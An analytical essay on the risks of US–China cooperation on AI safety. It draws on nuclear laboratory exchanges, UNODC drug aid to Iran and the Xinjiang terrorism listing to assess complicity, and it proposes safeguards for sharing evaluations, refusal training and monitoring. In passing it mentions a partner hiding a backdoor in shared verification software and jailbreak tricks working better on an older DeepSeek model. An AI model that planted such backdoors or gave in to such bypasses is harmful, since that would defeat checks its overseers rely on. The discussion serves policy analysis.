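The exchanges ended because of a dispute over espionage. In 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, began investigating whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. It then extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a warhead carried on American submarine missiles.

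The committee's public report came out on 25 May 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999). It accused China of stealing design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. US agencies and Congress discouraged further contact with Chinese scientists. Beijing cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, and the exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories never recovered.

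Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) soon found serious faults in the report. In their Stanford critique, *The Cox Committee Report*, they objected that the committee did not separate what China had stolen from what it had developed itself or read in public sources. The committee also said that security at the laboratories failed to meet "even minimal standards" without defining them. One of the allegedly stolen designs, the neutron bomb, was meant for massed tanks and had little relevance to a Chinese threat to the United States.

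Panofsky added in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not weighed possible losses against the benefits of working together. The Los Angeles Times reported in *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side* that two Energy Department officials disagreed sharply about the damage, and that the committee relied heavily on the more alarmed one. Cox's office published a reply to Panofsky, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists alongside the Stanford critique.

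Even so, the US intelligence community's own assessment, released in April 1999, concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). A review panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It was unclear how much China had gained. A senior intelligence official said experts did not know whether it had acquired secret documents or picked up careless remarks at conferences, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

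The safeguards projects of 1997 and 1998 can't have been the source of what the informant revealed in 1995. Earlier visits might have been, since scientists can reveal too much in informal conversation. Hecker ran one of the suspected laboratories for 11 years, so he is not a neutral witness, but he is right that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with passing it to China. The program ended without public evidence that the safeguards work had leaked anything.

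When both sides tried to revive the exchanges after 2003, they disagreed about how to describe the earlier cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the Energy Department to state in a letter that the cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian would not drop "beneficial" because the Cox Report had also hurt the reputations of Chinese weapons scientists, whose own relatives suspected them of copying American work.

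Civilian cooperation fared better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on threats such as nuclear terrorism. Hecker credits this kind of work with large improvements at China's civilian sites but doesn't know how much of it the weapons complex adopted. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the American nonprofit NTI (2026). In July, NTI co-hosted a meeting of experts from both countries at Beijing's nuclear security centre.

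### Four ways AI cooperation can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers that includes Singer, applied similar reasoning to AI. They asked whether joint work on the technical side of AI safety could:

- **advance AI everywhere**, because a safety method also makes models more capable;
- **help the rival catch up**, by giving it knowledge or resources that the leader already has;
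- **expose other secrets**, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers must understand to estimate the risk of cyberattack;
- **give a partner a chance to do harm**, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues considered these risks in four areas of research. They judged verification and protocols less challenging for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they added that governments need not avoid the harder two. They based this ranking on published research and examples. They did not measure how much a shared tool would speed up a rival, and they left the benefits of each area for later work.

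Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The check can be limited to that claim, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors inside a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security. A partner that helped write the verification software could also hide a flaw in it that would let the partner cheat, so the group suggests developing the software in the open and paying people to find flaws.

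Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard format for reporting incidents or a rule about what a company does when a model crosses a danger threshold. They mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals little. Politics is the greater danger, because governments and companies often use standards bodies to favour their own products.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster shared for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model. Software for running tests is safer to share, and Britain's AI Safety Institute and a Singaporean foundation have both released such tools.

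The risk of cooperating on evaluations depends on what the partners share. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which improved its results on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival who learned a new technique like this could use it the same day to improve the performance of its own models.

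### Training a model to refuse

RAND's main example of dual use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to shape how a chatbot behaves. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences.
3. They adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

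If the raters prefer a polite refusal whenever someone asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the model learns to refuse. If they also prefer a refusal when someone asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the model learns that too. The training procedure is the same, and only the raters' instructions differ. RAND warns that developers can use it to instil either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology.

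Bucknall and colleagues also mention this technique, but because it can improve a model's performance as well as its safety. Their four risks do not include helping a government censor or monitor its citizens, and this omission affects their advice. To avoid exposing secrets about cyberattacks, they suggest that rivals evaluate less sensitive behaviour, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would protect national security, but American and Chinese officials would end up arguing about what is false.

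RAND's example also needs a qualification. Human feedback training is public knowledge, and Chinese developers already use it, so explaining the basic method again would give a censor little help. Sharing newer methods that make refusals harder to bypass is a more serious concern. Standard tricks for bypassing refusals worked far more often on an older DeepSeek model than on similar American systems, so Chinese developers could use the help. But the same methods could also strengthen political refusals, so blocking a trick that a terrorist could use might also block a student who uses it to read about Tiananmen.

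### Sorting what could be shared

Considering how useful an item would be to a censor, as well as to a competitor, changes the assessment of the items most likely to come up in talks. The ratings below extend the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues and RAND to censorship, and assume the recipient does not already have the item.

| Item | Help to a rival's AI | Help to a censor |
|---|---|---|
| Format for incident notices | Very little | Very little, if it covers break-ins and physical damage but not content |
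| Evaluation protocols: who tests, when, and what follows a failure | Little | Some, if "harmful content" counts as a failure |
| Verification tools | Little, though inspectors may see hardware | Little for checking computing power; more for tracing who made a video |
| Test data on weapons or hacking | Much | Little, unless the software that scores the answers comes with it |
| Training methods | Often much | Much |

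Test data and training methods are both among the riskier things to share, but for different reasons. A hostile developer can use a set of questions about pathogens to measure and improve a model's knowledge of them, and the correct answers may themselves be dangerous. The same questions are of little use to a censor, who needs questions about politics and already has them. A training method contains no secrets about pathogens, but it can be applied to any subject, including politics.

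Partners can reduce some of these risks by sharing only part of an item. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that a laboratory can run an evaluation without seeing the test data. A Chinese developer could then learn, without receiving the questions, that its model had failed a bioweapons test. Nobody has an equivalent for training methods, because the recipient has to know how a method works to use it.

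### Where the researchers disagree

RAND and Bucknall et al. agree that incident reporting and risk management procedures are good places to start. RAND says the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations it examined required some form of it.

RAND and Bucknall and colleagues disagree about technical work. RAND thinks the "safer bet" may be to avoid it, because even safety research can help improve capabilities. For example, RAND notes that research on how models work internally, done largely to make AI safer, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research, which can be highly technical, among the easier areas for cooperation. RAND does not discuss verification, so the two positions are compatible if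 joint work is limited to claims that both sides can already describe. But someone who follows RAND's general rule would turn down projects that Bucknall and colleagues would consider.

The dispute partly depends on how much a short lead is worth. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, but argues that even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A few months of better safeguards in China could matter for the same reason. RAND also raises the same worry about China that came up with Pakistan, that better "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organizations drive faster. An army that trusts its AI more may use it for more tasks, including some it still can't do reliably.

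Hecker found that scientists needed to build trust through joint research before they could discuss weapons safety, and that officials who allowed only the safest subjects lost contact with the people who mattered most. RAND also wants American and Chinese AI experts to start building relationships now, but thinks they can do so while discussing governance, without doing joint research first. The nuclear record does not show which order works better, because the Cox Report ended the narrow program after less than two years of joint projects.

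The US–China AI dialogue may soon face the same choice over testing advanced models. Officials could share protocols, such as who runs the tests and which results should delay a release, or elicitation techniques, such as the prompts that get the most out of a model. Sharing those techniques could help either side build a more capable model. Chinese engineers may well find the protocols dull and ask for the prompts, much as the weapons scientists in 1994 wanted to talk about shock waves.

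## Drug enforcement in Iran, counter-terrorism in Xinjiang, and the charge of complicity

Both the Iranian and Xinjiang cases began as narrow cooperation against a danger that the governments all said they wanted to reduce. European governments paid for scanners and sniffer dogs to help Iranian police catch drug smugglers, and Iranian courts sentenced many smugglers to death. In 2002 the United States and the United Nations added a small Uyghur group to their terrorism lists, and China used the label to justify repression in Xinjiang. The worry about sharing AI safety research is that the recipient will use it for something else, but the Iranian police used foreign help as the donors intended, and people died because of it.

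### From a border scanner to an execution

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) opened an office in Iran in 1999. Heroin from Afghanistan crosses Iran on its way to Europe, so European governments had good reason to pay for stronger border policing. They gave $14.9 million for Iranian drug enforcement from 1998, including $9 million from Britain, according to *European Aid for Executions* (2015), a report by Reprieve, a British charity that campaigns against the death penalty.

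One project ran from 2007 to 2011 with money from Britain, Belgium, Ireland and France. It set up border offices in Zahedan and Dogharun and supplied satellite phones, dogs and body scanners. Equipment like this could lead to an execution in four steps:

1. Border police search more people and find more drugs.
2. The drugs weigh enough for a death sentence. Until 2017, 30 grams of heroin was enough.
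3. A Revolutionary Court convicts the carrier, often after a few minutes and without an independent lawyer.
4. The prison hangs the carrier, usually without any public announcement.

UNODC's targets added to this pressure. UNODC measured its projects' success by arrests, convictions and the size of seizures, so a project could be rated a success for sending more people to courts that would condemn them.

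Many of those people were poor and knew little about the trade. In 2020 Iranian police arrested Parvin Mousavi, a mother of two with cancer. Someone had paid her about €15 to carry five kilograms of morphine, which she believed was medicine. *Aiding Executions*, a study of foreign aid to drug police, reports that the authorities hanged her in May 2024 (Provost, Snip and Bychawski, 2026).

According to a 2008 evaluation, UNODC also helped update the drug categories in a draft bill, apparently in the hope of milder sentences. Iran's 2011 amendment to its drug law instead extended the death penalty to more drugs, including methamphetamine. Provost and colleagues think UNODC's advice on categories contributed to that change.

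The number of executions the aid caused is much harder to establish. Reprieve lists 1,631 executions as "enabled" by Belgium, which gave less than $700,000, but that figure includes every drug execution Reprieve counted in Iran while Belgium was a donor. Iran would surely have carried out many of them without Belgian money. The evidence that aid helped police catch people who were later hanged is strong, but it does not support a death toll for each donor.

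### The donors who left and the law that changed

In guidance issued in 2011, UNODC warned that even training border guards could make the agency internationally responsible if the guards caught smugglers whom courts then sentenced to death. It added that it might have to freeze or withdraw its support if executions continued after high-level protests.

The agency stayed, but some donors withdrew their funding. Ireland stopped paying in 2011 because of the death penalty. Denmark followed in 2013, when its development minister, Christian Friis Bach, said that "the donations are leading to executions". Britain later told Reprieve that it had also stopped for that reason. France was still funding a project in 2014.

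UNODC's director at the time, Yuri Fedotov, argued that if the agency pulled out, Iran might let the drugs it was seizing flow to Europe. But Iran has a serious opium and heroin problem of its own, so it would have reason to keep seizing drugs. People who have worked with the agency expect it to argue also that it has more influence if it stays. That influence is useful only if the agency is willing to use it. Paul Janssen, who led an independent evaluation of the Iran programme, told Provost and colleagues that the head of UNODC's office there "almost explicitly forbade" him to raise human rights in his report.

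In 2017 Iran raised the death-penalty threshold for drugs such as heroin to 500 grams and let courts review earlier sentences. An Iranian lawmaker later said the change might have spared as many as 6,000 prisoners from execution. The figures below come from Iran Human Rights' *Executions for Drug-related Charges in 2025*. The Oslo-based group collects reports from inside the country because Iran announces very few of these executions.

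| Period | Drug executions in Iran | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | at least 403 a year on average | Three European donors withdraw |
| 2018–2020 | about 26 a year on average | The new law is in force |
| 2024 | 503 | Japan pays for dogs and drug detectors |
| 2025 | at least 795 | War with Israel in June |

Iran Human Rights credits the new law mainly to international pressure, above all from European governments that refused to fund more projects. This is plausible but uncertain, because Iran changed the law at least four years after Denmark and Ireland had left and was also under pressure at home. Withdrawal probably helped Iranian reformers make their case, but it did not save lives quickly.

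Iran's executions for drug offences began to climb again in 2021 and by 2025 had reached nearly twice the average from before the reform. Harm Reduction International, a group that campaigns for health-based drug policies, counted 955 that year. Iran has executed at least 2,132 people for drug offences since January 2018, according to Iran Human Rights.

Japan has replaced Europe as the main donor. It gave $9.8 million of the roughly $10 million in aid for Iranian drug control that Provost and colleagues traced for 2015 to 2024. Most of Japan's money came in 2022, largely for inspection equipment at a port. Executions were already rising by then, so Japanese aid did not start the increase. Iran Human Rights thinks the authorities wanted to frighten people out of protesting and found that hanging poor drug offenders attracted less foreign criticism than hanging protesters. If so, the lack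 of foreign criticism may have mattered more than the equipment.

Some of UNODC's other work in Iran did not contribute to prosecutions. Researchers credit UNODC with helping to set up the country's first methadone clinics, which treat people addicted to heroin. A donor that wanted to reduce drug harm without helping the police could have funded those clinics. In its 2015–2021 programme, UNODC spent three times as much on cutting the supply of drugs as on reducing the harm they do.

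### A terrorist label for Xinjiang

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Chinese government began describing Uyghur opponents as part of international terrorism. Some American officials doubted this. Early in 2002, the US assistant secretary of state for democracy and human rights said that China had chosen to label everyone who advocated greater freedom in Xinjiang as a terrorist, and that "we don't think that's correct".

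Within months, the United States gave China much of what it wanted. The US Treasury added the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small militant group, to its sanctions list, in a bulletin reproduced as OFAC's *Bush-Liste 17* (2002). The United States then joined China, Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan in asking the UN to list the group, according to *U.N. Asked to Designate Turkistan Group as Financier of Terrorism* (2002). The UN listed it on 11 September 2002, citing links to al-Qaeda, according to the UN Security Council's *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*. The listing required governments to freeze the group's assets.

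Sean Roberts, an anthropologist at George Washington University, argues that the United States traded the listing for Chinese support in its war on terror. Dunst (2021), in *Book Review*, found his evidence ample. The listing covered one group in Afghanistan, but China used the idea of a Uyghur terrorist threat much more widely. Roberts also argues that the listing set a precedent for seeing Uyghurs in general as a terrorist problem, according to Axios' *The U.S. war on terror made life worse for China's Uighurs* (2020).

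China could apply the terrorist label widely because it defines terrorism so broadly. Its definition includes thought and speech that aim, through violence, sabotage or threat, to "split the state" or influence national policy. Roberts defines terrorism more narrowly, as political violence that deliberately targets civilians. He counts very few such attacks by Uyghurs since 2001, although they include the 2014 knife attack at Kunming railway station, which killed 31 people. Dunst reports that by 2015 a Chinese justice official was suggesting that about 30% of Uyghur villagers were "polluted by religious extremism" and needed "concentrated education".

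The mass internment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang began in 2017. The UN human rights office later published an assessment of China's policies against terrorism and extremism there (OHCHR, 2022). It found that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*.

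The camps came fifteen years after the listing, which did not cause them on its own. In an interview, *The War on the Uyghurs* (Robertson, 2021), Roberts said that China's real motives had little to do with terrorism and more to do with a long history of colonial rule, Xi's nationalism and plans for trade routes through the region. But he thinks the language of counter-terrorism was more than an excuse, because many officials came to believe it. It also let them blame Islam itself, which made it easier to move from punishing suspected militants to punishing Uyghurs as a people. On his account, the American contribution was real but indirect and hard to measure.

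In an order dated 20 October 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo removed ETIM from the US Terrorist Exclusion List, which is mainly used in immigration cases. An official told Radio Free Asia that the United States had seen no credible sign of the group's existence for over ten years (*US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*). But the United States kept its financial sanctions on the group because the UN listing required them, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020*. The UN kept the group on its list after a review that ended in November 2020, according to a copy of the entry in *Meklēšana sankciju sarakstos*, a government sanctions database run by FIU Latvia.

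Washington took 18 years to withdraw part of the label, and it cannot remove the UN listing alone because the sanctions committee decides by consensus and China has a seat. Negotiators should remember this if Beijing proposes a joint list of "malicious nonstate actors" to be denied access to advanced AI, because a state could quickly add a dissident group and then block its removal for decades.

### Knowledge and intent in law

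Lawyers usually start from Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under this article, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and if the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. A separate set of articles from 2011 applies a similar rule to international organisations such as UNODC.

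The official commentary on Article 16 is stricter, requiring that the state give the help "with a view to facilitating" the wrong and that the help actually do so. Reprieve mentions this requirement but then argues that European donors would bear some responsibility if they knew that executions were likely. The text of Article 16 supports that argument, but the commentary makes it much harder to sustain, since Denmark and Britain clearly did not pay for dogs so that smugglers would be hanged. A donor could therefore face a moral objection to its aid even if a court would not hold it legally responsible.

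The law also requires that the state receiving the help commit an international wrong. Iran has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows the death penalty only for the "most serious crimes". UN experts have repeatedly said that drug offences do not qualify. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so it would be difficult to show that ordinary political censorship breaks China's treaty obligations. But China has ratified treaties against torture and racial discrimination. American help with censorship would therefore be harder to challenge under Article 16 than American help that led to torture in Xinjiang, even if the Americans knew about the abuse in both cases.

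### Degrees of complicity and rotten compromises

Chiara Lepora, who had worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a helper who knows about a wrong can be complicit in it without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. One of the book's main cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where aid agencies fed hungry people while organisers of the killing controlled the camps.

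Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on:

- **gravity:** how bad the main wrong is;
- **contribution:** how much the help adds to it, and how directly;
- **knowledge:** whether the helper knew, or should have known, about the wrong and about its own part in it;
- **shared purpose:** whether the helper also wanted the wrong to happen.

By this standard, the donors to UNODC's work in Iran were fairly deeply complicit. The wrong was grave, the equipment helped police catch particular people, and the agency's own guidance described the link. The donors wanted the arrests that led to executions, though not the executions themselves. The ETIM listing is a weaker case of complicity. The wrong that followed was even larger, but the contribution was indirect, and nobody in 2002 could have foreseen mass internment, although American officials knew that China called peaceful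 critics terrorists.

Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can sometimes be the least bad choice, so showing that a government would be complicit does not settle what it should do. For example, a doctor who refuses to enter a camp run by killers avoids contributing to their wrongs but also abandons the children in the camp.

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a compromise rotten if it helps establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one built on cruelty and humiliation. He thinks governments should refuse such compromises even for the sake of peace. One of his examples is the bargain that protected slavery in the US Constitution.

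The idea of a rotten agreement is more useful if "maintain" refers only to supporting the cruelty itself, for example by returning refugees to their persecutors or by supplying the means to find them. An agreement to warn each other about runaway software does neither. A warning that prevented an AI accident from blacking out Chinese cities would in a sense help keep the Communist Party in power, because such an accident might weaken it. But if that made an agreement rotten, so would selling China vaccines.

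### Four AI measures

The same questions have different answers for four measures that American and Chinese officials might adopt. The table assumes that Chinese authorities use whatever they receive in the ways current Chinese law requires.

| Measure | Likely abuse | What the help would add | Degree of complicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost none | Facts about a break-in or a failure | Very low |
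| Shared evaluation methods | Better tests for banned opinions | Little, because regulators already have such tests | Low, if the methods cover only weapons and hacking |
| Shared refusal training | Chatbots that are harder to coax into discussing banned subjects | A better tool that works for any subject | Moderate |
| Joint monitoring of users | Arrest of people who ask suspicious questions | Names, or the means to find them | High |

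An incident channel gives the recipient information about a machine. If Washington warns Beijing that a company's AI agent has entered a hospital network in Chengdu, the police can do little with that warning to harm a dissident. The risk would rise if the warning included user data, such as the account of whoever started the agent, so officials should leave this out unless it is needed to stop the damage.

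Evaluation methods are also fairly safe to share. If an American institute explains how it decides whether a model has failed a test on nerve agents, a Chinese censor learns little, since developers in China must already keep a large bank of political questions. The institute would know in general that its partner's government censors chatbots, but that knowledge alone would not make it complicit, because it would add almost nothing to the censorship.

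Refusal training is a harder case because, as the comparison with nuclear locks showed, the same method can block instructions for a weapon or questions about Tiananmen. Chinese law requires the political use, so an American company that shared a better method would know that its partner had to use it, or something like it, to refuse political questions. This wrong is less grave than an execution, and the improvement might be small. Sharing the method could be justified if it also prevented a serious attack, but supporters would have to accept that they were also helping the censor.

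Joint monitoring comes closest to the Iranian case. A foreign partner would help detect a suspect, the local police would make the arrest, and a court that the partner did not trust would decide the punishment. The danger is greater when the crime is rare, because even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 of them are planning a biological attack. A detector that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged would be plotters.

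How the authorities respond to an alarm matters more than the detector's accuracy. If an officer makes a phone call and apologises, a false alarm is a nuisance. But a Uyghur veterinary student who asked about anthrax in sheep might face a much more dangerous investigation, because the authorities already treat her community as a source of terrorism. If the two governments had set a joint target for the number of suspects identified, they would have repeated UNODC's mistake of counting arrests as success.

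In a narrower version, scientists would agree on which laboratory steps are most dangerous, and each government would screen its own users. This would be less objectionable because nobody would send names across the border. Chinese police might still arrest innocent people, but the foreign scientists would have contributed something more like shared evaluation methods than a list of suspects.

### Whether a shared danger justifies silence

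A measure that doesn't help censors can still harm people if governments stay silent about abuse to secure it. A prisoner in Xinjiang has few advocates, and foreign governments are among the most powerful. If they go quiet to protect an AI agreement, they abandon her. A stable agreement may also help her jailers stay in power, because foreign governments that rely on Beijing for warnings have another reason to avoid a quarrel. Better AI surveillance could meanwhile make an authoritarian state harder to remove, so helping it survive might harm generations not yet born.

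Supporters of cooperation can answer that the prisoner would also die in a catastrophe. In a crowded camp with poor medical care, she would be especially vulnerable to an engineered pathogen. If an agreement makes such a catastrophe less likely, it protects her as well as her guards and preserves the chance that she will be freed. Refusing the agreement in her name could leave her worse off.

This is a good argument for cooperation, but it justifies silence only if Beijing would refuse to cooperate when other governments kept criticizing it. Suppose the chance of reaching a useful agreement is 85% if Washington stays silent and 80% if it speaks out. Silence then adds only five percentage points to the chance of an agreement that Washington would probably have reached anyway.

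The earlier cases suggest that staying silent on human rights often gains little. Reagan raised the cases of Soviet prisoners and still signed an arms treaty, and Biden raised Xinjiang with Xi at the same meeting that restarted climate talks. China may be less tolerant of such criticism now, since its foreign minister says that the "respect" promised in September 2026 includes respect for its political system. But no public evidence shows that Beijing has made silence on human rights a condition of the AI dialogue.

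Someone who fears human extinction could reply that even a five-percentage-point better chance of preventing it is worth more than any number of speeches. This is the hardest reply to answer, because the arithmetic is right if the agreement reduces the risk that much. But the same arithmetic would also justify handing over a Uyghur refugee if Beijing asked for one, and then another. A government that says it will accept any terms invites its partner to demand more, as Kerry found after calling failure on climate "not an option". Margalit's limit is useful here because it lets both sides know in advance that some concessions are ruled out.

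Silence about repression can also make an agreement less safe. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19. An AI incident channel depends on people like him, since an engineer has to report a failure before a government can pass on the warning. A foreign official who asks Beijing to protect such people is both defending free speech and reducing catastrophic risk.

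Not every official in the AI talks has to raise Xinjiang at every session. A specialist on model testing can reasonably leave it to an ambassador, much as Kerry left forced labour to others, but only if the ambassador is free to bring it up. The argument from shared danger can justify dividing the work this way, but not ordering the ambassador to keep quiet.

### British and UN checks on security aid

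Governments already have procedures for deciding whether security aid will contribute to abuse. Britain's guidance on overseas security and justice assistance requires officials to judge whether the aid carries a serious risk of contributing "directly or significantly" to a human rights violation, and to look for ways to reduce that risk. Reprieve notes that the guidance lists the death penalty first among its examples of abuses.

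The UN's human rights due diligence policy covers UN bodies that support non-UN security forces. Before providing support, a UN body must assess whether the recipients are likely to commit grave violations. If the risk is real, the UN body must take steps to reduce it. If violations continue without an adequate response, it must pause or end its support.

The British test is whether the aid would contribute to an abuse, while the UN policy applies even if the abuse has nothing to do with the aid. Suppose foreign experts offer to teach a police unit how to guard a pathogen laboratory, and the same unit tortures prisoners. The British guidance might allow the training, because securing the laboratory would not contribute to the torture. The UN policy would require a UN agency providing the training to act on the torture, and to stop the training if the torture continued.

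Neither check works unless someone is willing to refuse aid. In 2023, while executions were rising, UNODC launched a new Iran programme with a budget of $22 million, almost $9 million more than the previous programme's. In a 2025 evaluation of the agency's work in Southeast Asia, independent reviewers found that staff often saw due diligence as a "procedural formality". UNODC also has little money to fall back on, since donors specified how to spend all but about 1% of its 2025 budget. Britain's foreign ministry refused to tell Reprieve how it had assessed its aid for drug enforcement in Iran and Pakistan, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had taken the guidance seriously.

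The British guidance binds only British officials and the UN policy only UN bodies, so neither governs the US–China dialogue. Washington could still ask the same questions, and they would lead to different conditions for each measure:

- **Incident channel:** a short review to keep personal data out of the notices.
- **Evaluation methods:** a named technical institute as the recipient, a fixed list of subjects, and no software for scoring political answers.
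- **Refusal training:** a written promise not to use the method on political speech, which Chinese developers could hardly make under current law. Without it, officials should probably refuse to share the method.
- **Joint monitoring:** no exchange of names or accounts, and no work with police units that have a record of torture or arbitrary detention.

Officials should publish the assessments, with any dangerous technical details removed, and give someone outside the negotiating team the power to stop a project. Negotiators want their agreement to survive, so they are badly placed to decide when its side effects have become too serious.

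The power to suspend help should also vary with the measure. Denmark could stop paying for Iranian drug enforcement without putting Danes in much danger. If Washington closed an incident channel in protest at arrests in Xinjiang, both countries would lose their warnings without freeing any of the prisoners. Suspending work with the police while keeping the channel open would make more sense.
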